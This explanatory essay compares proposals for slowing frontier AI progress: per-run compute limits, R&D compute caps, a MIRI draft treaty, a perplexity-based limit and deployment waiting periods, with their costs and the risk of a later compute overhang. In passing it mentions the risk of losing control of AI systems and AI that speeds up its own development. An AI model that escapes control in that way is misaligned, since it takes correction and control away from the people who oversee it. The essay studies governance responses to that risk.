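Developers are unlikely to catch up fully because they learn from each step up in scale. A company would probably do better at a 10^28 FLOP run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Stronger models also speed up research, bring in revenue and attract investors and researchers. A developer held back for three years would have missed some of these benefits and might own fewer chips than it otherwise would.

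How much a developer misses while a limit is in force depends on the limit's design. Under a per-run limit, a developer can forecast the results of large runs from small ones but gets no practice at carrying out large runs. Under an R&D allocation cap, it can still earn money from customers and buy chips, but it has less compute for discovering algorithms. Plan A would allow both the revenue and the published research to continue, so developers might catch up more fully afterward than under either limit.

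A limit could even leave developers ahead of where they would have been without it. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that a shortage of compute would push researchers to find more efficient methods. If some of these also worked at large scale, developers could do more with a given amount of compute once it became available. The essay's author was sceptical, because companies already have a strong incentive to look for better algorithms and some of these depend on large runs.

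### Early time against later speed

An overhang does no harm if the limit never ends, and little if it ends gradually. Suppose the developer that could do runs 2,500 times larger than the limit kept doubling its chips every year. If regulators raised the limit tenfold a year, the gap would shrink fivefold a year and close in just under five years. Governments can plan a gradual end like this, but a court ruling, an expiry date or alarm about a rival's progress could end the limit suddenly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and later resume from a worse position, and contrasts this with adjusting the speed of development as risks change.

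A pause may be worthwhile even if it risks ending suddenly. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a policy harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained before it. Suppose a 36-month pause breaks down and turns a 12-month explosion into one of about half a month, as in Davidson's example for 2033. The pause adds 36 months before the explosion and removes 11.5 months from it. If only the amount of safety work matters, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during the explosion is worth more than about three months before it. If the agreement had an even chance of lasting until governments could lift it gradually, that threshold would rise to about six months.

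A month during the explosion could easily be worth that much, because researchers would have stronger AI systems to study and to help them. For this reason, AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable when AI is close to becoming very dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends moving slowly through the critical range of capabilities and adjusting the policy as evidence arrives. Plan A partly addresses this concern, since it would pause AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and use those systems for safety research.

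A constant cap on R&D allocation does worse on this test. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) estimates that most of the time such a cap gains comes at relatively low levels of capability. A deployment lag would slow progress more at higher levels. The proposal also concedes that international agreements can build up more unused compute than American rules alone. It expects American rules alone to last only about a year unless China also slows down, so a short domestic limit may not need a plan for destroying chips.

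## What do current proposals combine, and at what cost?

Most complete proposals combine a limit on compute with another rule, such as a ban on certain research or a minimum share of chips for safety work. One proposal allows training runs a thousand times larger than another does, and some set no limit on single runs.

### A treaty that bans large runs and some research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is the strictest of these designs. It combines the rules described earlier (no training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites) with a cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Without this lower cap, a developer could use almost 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to improve a large model trained before the treaty. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every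 other country.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider a limit set too high much worse than one set too low. The main limit is close to the compute used to train some recent models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Better algorithms and data would also make a model trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty took effect.

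Scher and colleagues don't think limits on compute would be enough, because better algorithms would keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to watch. Progress can also jump without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an alternative to deep learning that needs far less compute, and then the treaty's thresholds would offer little protection.

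The treaty would therefore ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes verification harder, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also make sure that monitored training runs used only approved methods. A new method in one of these runs would be evidence of illegal research.

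Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be subject to this check because they need no approval. Two-thirds of the 36 advances Barnett studied each took less compute than that in total, so enforcing the ban would depend more on monitoring researchers than on monitoring chips.

The treaty also assumes that governments act early. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive inspections. Models may be close to that point. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

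### Aguirre's higher caps

Anthony Aguirre would cap all the compute behind a model at 10^27 FLOP and a running AI system at 10^20 FLOP/s. The first cap is a thousand times the treaty's limit, and the example developer with 100,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach it. Almost any experiment that companies do today would be legal, unless an AI agent designed it and regulators counted the compute behind the agent.

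The second cap equals the combined top speed of all the developer's chips. How much it would slow AI-driven research depends on what counts as one system. If 100,000 copies of a model work together on a research programme, a regulator could add up their speeds or treat each copy separately. Treated separately, each copy would be far below the cap.

### A cap, a tax and a backstop

Felipe Calero's June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* puts the main limit on research instead. Each company could use only a fixed amount of compute for R&D each year. As it approached the cap, it would pay a rising tax on its R&D compute, with an exemption for small developers. A separate limit would apply to each training run.

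The essay gives no figures, so here is an invented example in which the cap is 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, about a quarter of what the example developer's chips can do. The first 10^26 FLOP is untaxed, the next 10^26 is taxed at 50% of its cost, and the last 10^26 at 200%. At the earlier price of $1.4 million for 10^24 FLOP, the full allowance would cost $420 million in compute and $350 million in tax. With a per-run limit of 10^25 FLOP, the developer could divide the allowance into 30 runs of the maximum size or many thousands of small experiments.

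Calero prefers a hard cap for harms that could appear suddenly, such as losing control of an AI system, because a government can't easily work out which tax rate would keep companies below a dangerous level. A tax suits harms that grow smoothly, such as economic disruption. It lets companies continue their most valuable research, but slows them less as they become willing to pay more.

The per-run limit prevents a company from using its whole compute allowance on one enormous run. It also takes effect sooner, since Calero expects restrictions on R&D to bring benefits only in the medium to long term. It makes cheating harder too, because a company can disguise small experiments as serving customers more easily than a very large training run.

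Companies could earn a larger R&D allowance by getting regulators to approve a safety case, a structured argument that faster progress would be safe. This would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety research. But a cap on each company restricts only the leaders, so smaller rivals could catch up, and ideas would still spread between companies. Calero concedes that governments might need a cap on the whole field as well.

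### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project made its first domestic proposal in August 2026. Under the main version, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The example developer could use 5,000 of its 100,000 H100s for this, enough for about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year. It could put all of that compute into one training run 63 times as large as the draft treaty allows.

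Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum share for safety could start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and rise to 25% once the rules worked.

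Publication may discourage companies from testing safety methods on their best models if it would reveal how those models work, so the proposal allows some exceptions. It also assumes that safety research would still contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of the company's compute.

A company could get around the 70% minimum by selling compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. To prevent this, the proposal would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

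Compute for safety research could come from customers instead of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers early on cuts the risk to 51%. The best rule that also takes compute from capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

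Gan's result suggests that slowing research may add little once safety research has enough compute. But the result depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured, and on a limit on how much service customers can lose. It also leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe, which few people would accept.

### The 15% cap and its one-year delay

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler rule that would limit capabilities R&D to 15% of a company's compute, enforced through audited disclosures. The 15% limit is three times the share the August proposal would leave. The example developer could use 15,000 H100s, or about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

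The cap would also cover some customer service. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company uses 2% of its compute to answer customers whose conversations it later trains on. Including that compute raises its capabilities total from 64% to 66%.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% reduces research compute 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute grows 3.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI's research compute, growth would make up for the cut in about 13 months. A 5% share, as in the August proposal, would put research compute about two years behind, or 17 months if safety research contributes the equivalent of another 5%.

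This calculation treats compute as the only input to research. The delay would be longer if the company missed discoveries that would have sped up later work, and shorter if its researchers found ways to learn more from each experiment. The calculation also shows that any cap on a share of compute delays progress only once, instead of slowing it more and more, because research compute grows as fast after the initial cut as it did before.

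In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a different kind of limit, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a nine-month wait.

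Lifland also modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run while research continued. The delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A permanent limit on run size would do more than a short delay, but the result fits the earlier evidence that restricting large runs leaves most research intact. The estimate comes from a group that favours restricting research, and it relies on the group's own model of AI progress.

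*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the compute cap as about equal to the waiting period or slightly better. It recommends combining them if politics allows, because they slow progress most at different stages.

### A limit on prediction error

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring what training achieves instead of how much compute it takes. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss described earlier. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the text, so it falls as predictions improve.

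Developers would agree not to train models below a certain log-perplexity until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They could then set the next limit. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's measure falls to around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not set a limit there.

This design addresses a basic weakness of per-run limits. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a developer can train a better model under a FLOP limit, but can only train the same model with less compute under a loss limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better guide than compute for this reason.

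Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one company's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300, their scores, measured as loss per token, are 0.91 and 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that regulators could easily adjust for this, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

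Progress after pretraining is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, have similar scores because most of the improvement between them came from post-training. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Larsen and colleagues think post-training may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then improve AI further despite the limit.

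A developer could also worsen a model's score without making the model much less useful. For example, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still do excellent research. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a starting point that developers could later extend to post-training and research.

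### Lost benefits

All of these designs would delay some useful technology. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even a one-year delay could therefore lead to many preventable deaths. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would give up beneficial AI for as long as the treaty lasted, possibly decades, and would hurt industry and financial markets.

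They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these costs, and that people could keep using existing AI and developing narrow systems. This argument depends on how much a delay reduces the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce it if companies used the time to study current models, but he considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

Limits on research restrict present-day users less than limits on all chips do. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, cutting capabilities compute to 20% raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%, so the company could serve them with 2.7 times as many chips. Customers could use current models more but would wait longer for new ones. Calero opposes a ban on new data centres because it would also restrict these services and scientific tools such as AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes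 of proteins.

### Rival countries

Amodei also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. The longer estimate accounts for Chinese developers learning from American models and algorithms, which means an American slowdown would slow them too.

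The United States might keep its lead under a partial slowdown. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this advantage will matter more as AI systems take over research. Suppose American companies put 15% of their compute into capabilities research and Chinese companies put in 64%, the share in Dean and Larsen's example. At a nine-to-one ratio, American companies would still use about twice as much compute for this research (1.35 units to 0.64, where China's total is one unit).

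The comparison changes if the limit is stricter or China combines its resources. With a 5% share, American companies would use 0.45 units in total. Even with 15%, three American companies splitting the total equally would have 0.45 units each, less than a single Chinese project with 0.64. China could also gain chips if export controls failed.

The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government. If they race ahead, China might steal a superhuman model soon after they train it. A slower pace would give them time to improve security, and could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered. The US government could also lift the limit if China came close to catching up.

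Lifland nevertheless thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Scher and colleagues argue that even a US–China agreement would last only a couple of years without global enforcement before another country caught up.

### Legal authority and antitrust

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could, with little preparation, order companies to slow down, but acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits might also need that approval. The export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 were a much more limited intervention than setting a company's research budget would be.

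Amodei's outline for legislation would let the government use a defined administrative process to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over almost every decision, because methods for assessing the risk are still poor.

Companies could try to slow down without a new law, but competitors that agree to limit research or hold back products risk violating antitrust law. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. A legal cap would avoid this problem because companies wouldn't need to make a deal with one another. A company can also act alone, and Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

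### Misuse by governments

A government that can limit AI research could use this power to punish companies it dislikes or protect those it favours. Calero notes an argument for waiting to create such powers until they are needed, because officials who already have them may use them where they are unsuitable. The draft treaty raises wider concerns because it would have governments track researchers and concentrate chips at monitored sites.

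Scher and colleagues reply that the present course would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and controls shared among countries. These safeguards would do little to protect researchers in a country whose government already ignores legal limits.

Some limits are also easier for officials to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project would ideally cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, at perhaps 1% a month, so that companies could move faster when it was safe. But a biased assessor could exaggerate one company's risk, and nobody could prove it. A compute cap applies the same number to every company, and auditors can check whether a company exceeded it. Officials could still take bribes to ignore violations, but investigators would have a better chance of catching them.

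Leicht argues that being unprepared is also dangerous, because alarmed politicians with no workable plan may shut down a laboratory or ban new models outright. Leicht favours developing limits in advance, but warns that companies could easily game limits on inputs such as compute.

### Doubts about an explosion

If AI systems aren't about to accelerate their own development, a strict limit would have these drawbacks and little benefit. In a model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, the forecast of that acceleration depends heavily on one assumption. Researchers need to judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold at larger scale and whether the measured improvement will be useful in the real world. AI systems can practise the first kind of judgment by comparing predictions with results, but training them in the second is much harder.

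In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research judgment improves by about three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress. If both kinds of judgment in ronbodkin's model improve at that rate, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If one kind, judgment about real-world value, improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029, 20 months later. The later date still leaves little time to prepare a treaty, but it makes an emergency halt harder to justify.

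Proponents argue that a waiting period on new models would slow research relatively little if progress is slower than they expect, because it has its largest effect when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Leicht adds that even a modest acceleration could outpace legislators and cyberdefenders. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether strict limits should start now, but they all support trying moderate ones, such as reserving a minimum of 5 to 20% of compute for safety.

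### The designs compared

This table lists the main limits in each design. The percentages are shares of a company's total compute.

| Design | Limit on single runs or models | Limit on total compute or research | Other main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval above 10^22; post-training capped at 10^23 | At most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Ban on some research |
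| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, including earlier models and data | None | 10^20 FLOP/s for a running system |
| Calero | Backstop limit, no figure | Yearly cap on R&D compute, no figure | Rising tax below the cap |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | None | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Publication of safety research |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | None | At most 15% for capabilities R&D | Audited disclosures |
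| Pachocki | Minimum log-perplexity, no fixed figure | None | Next limit set after a monitoring milestone |
| Amodei | Government power to block dangerous models | None | Wait of 60 to 90 days before new models improve their successors |
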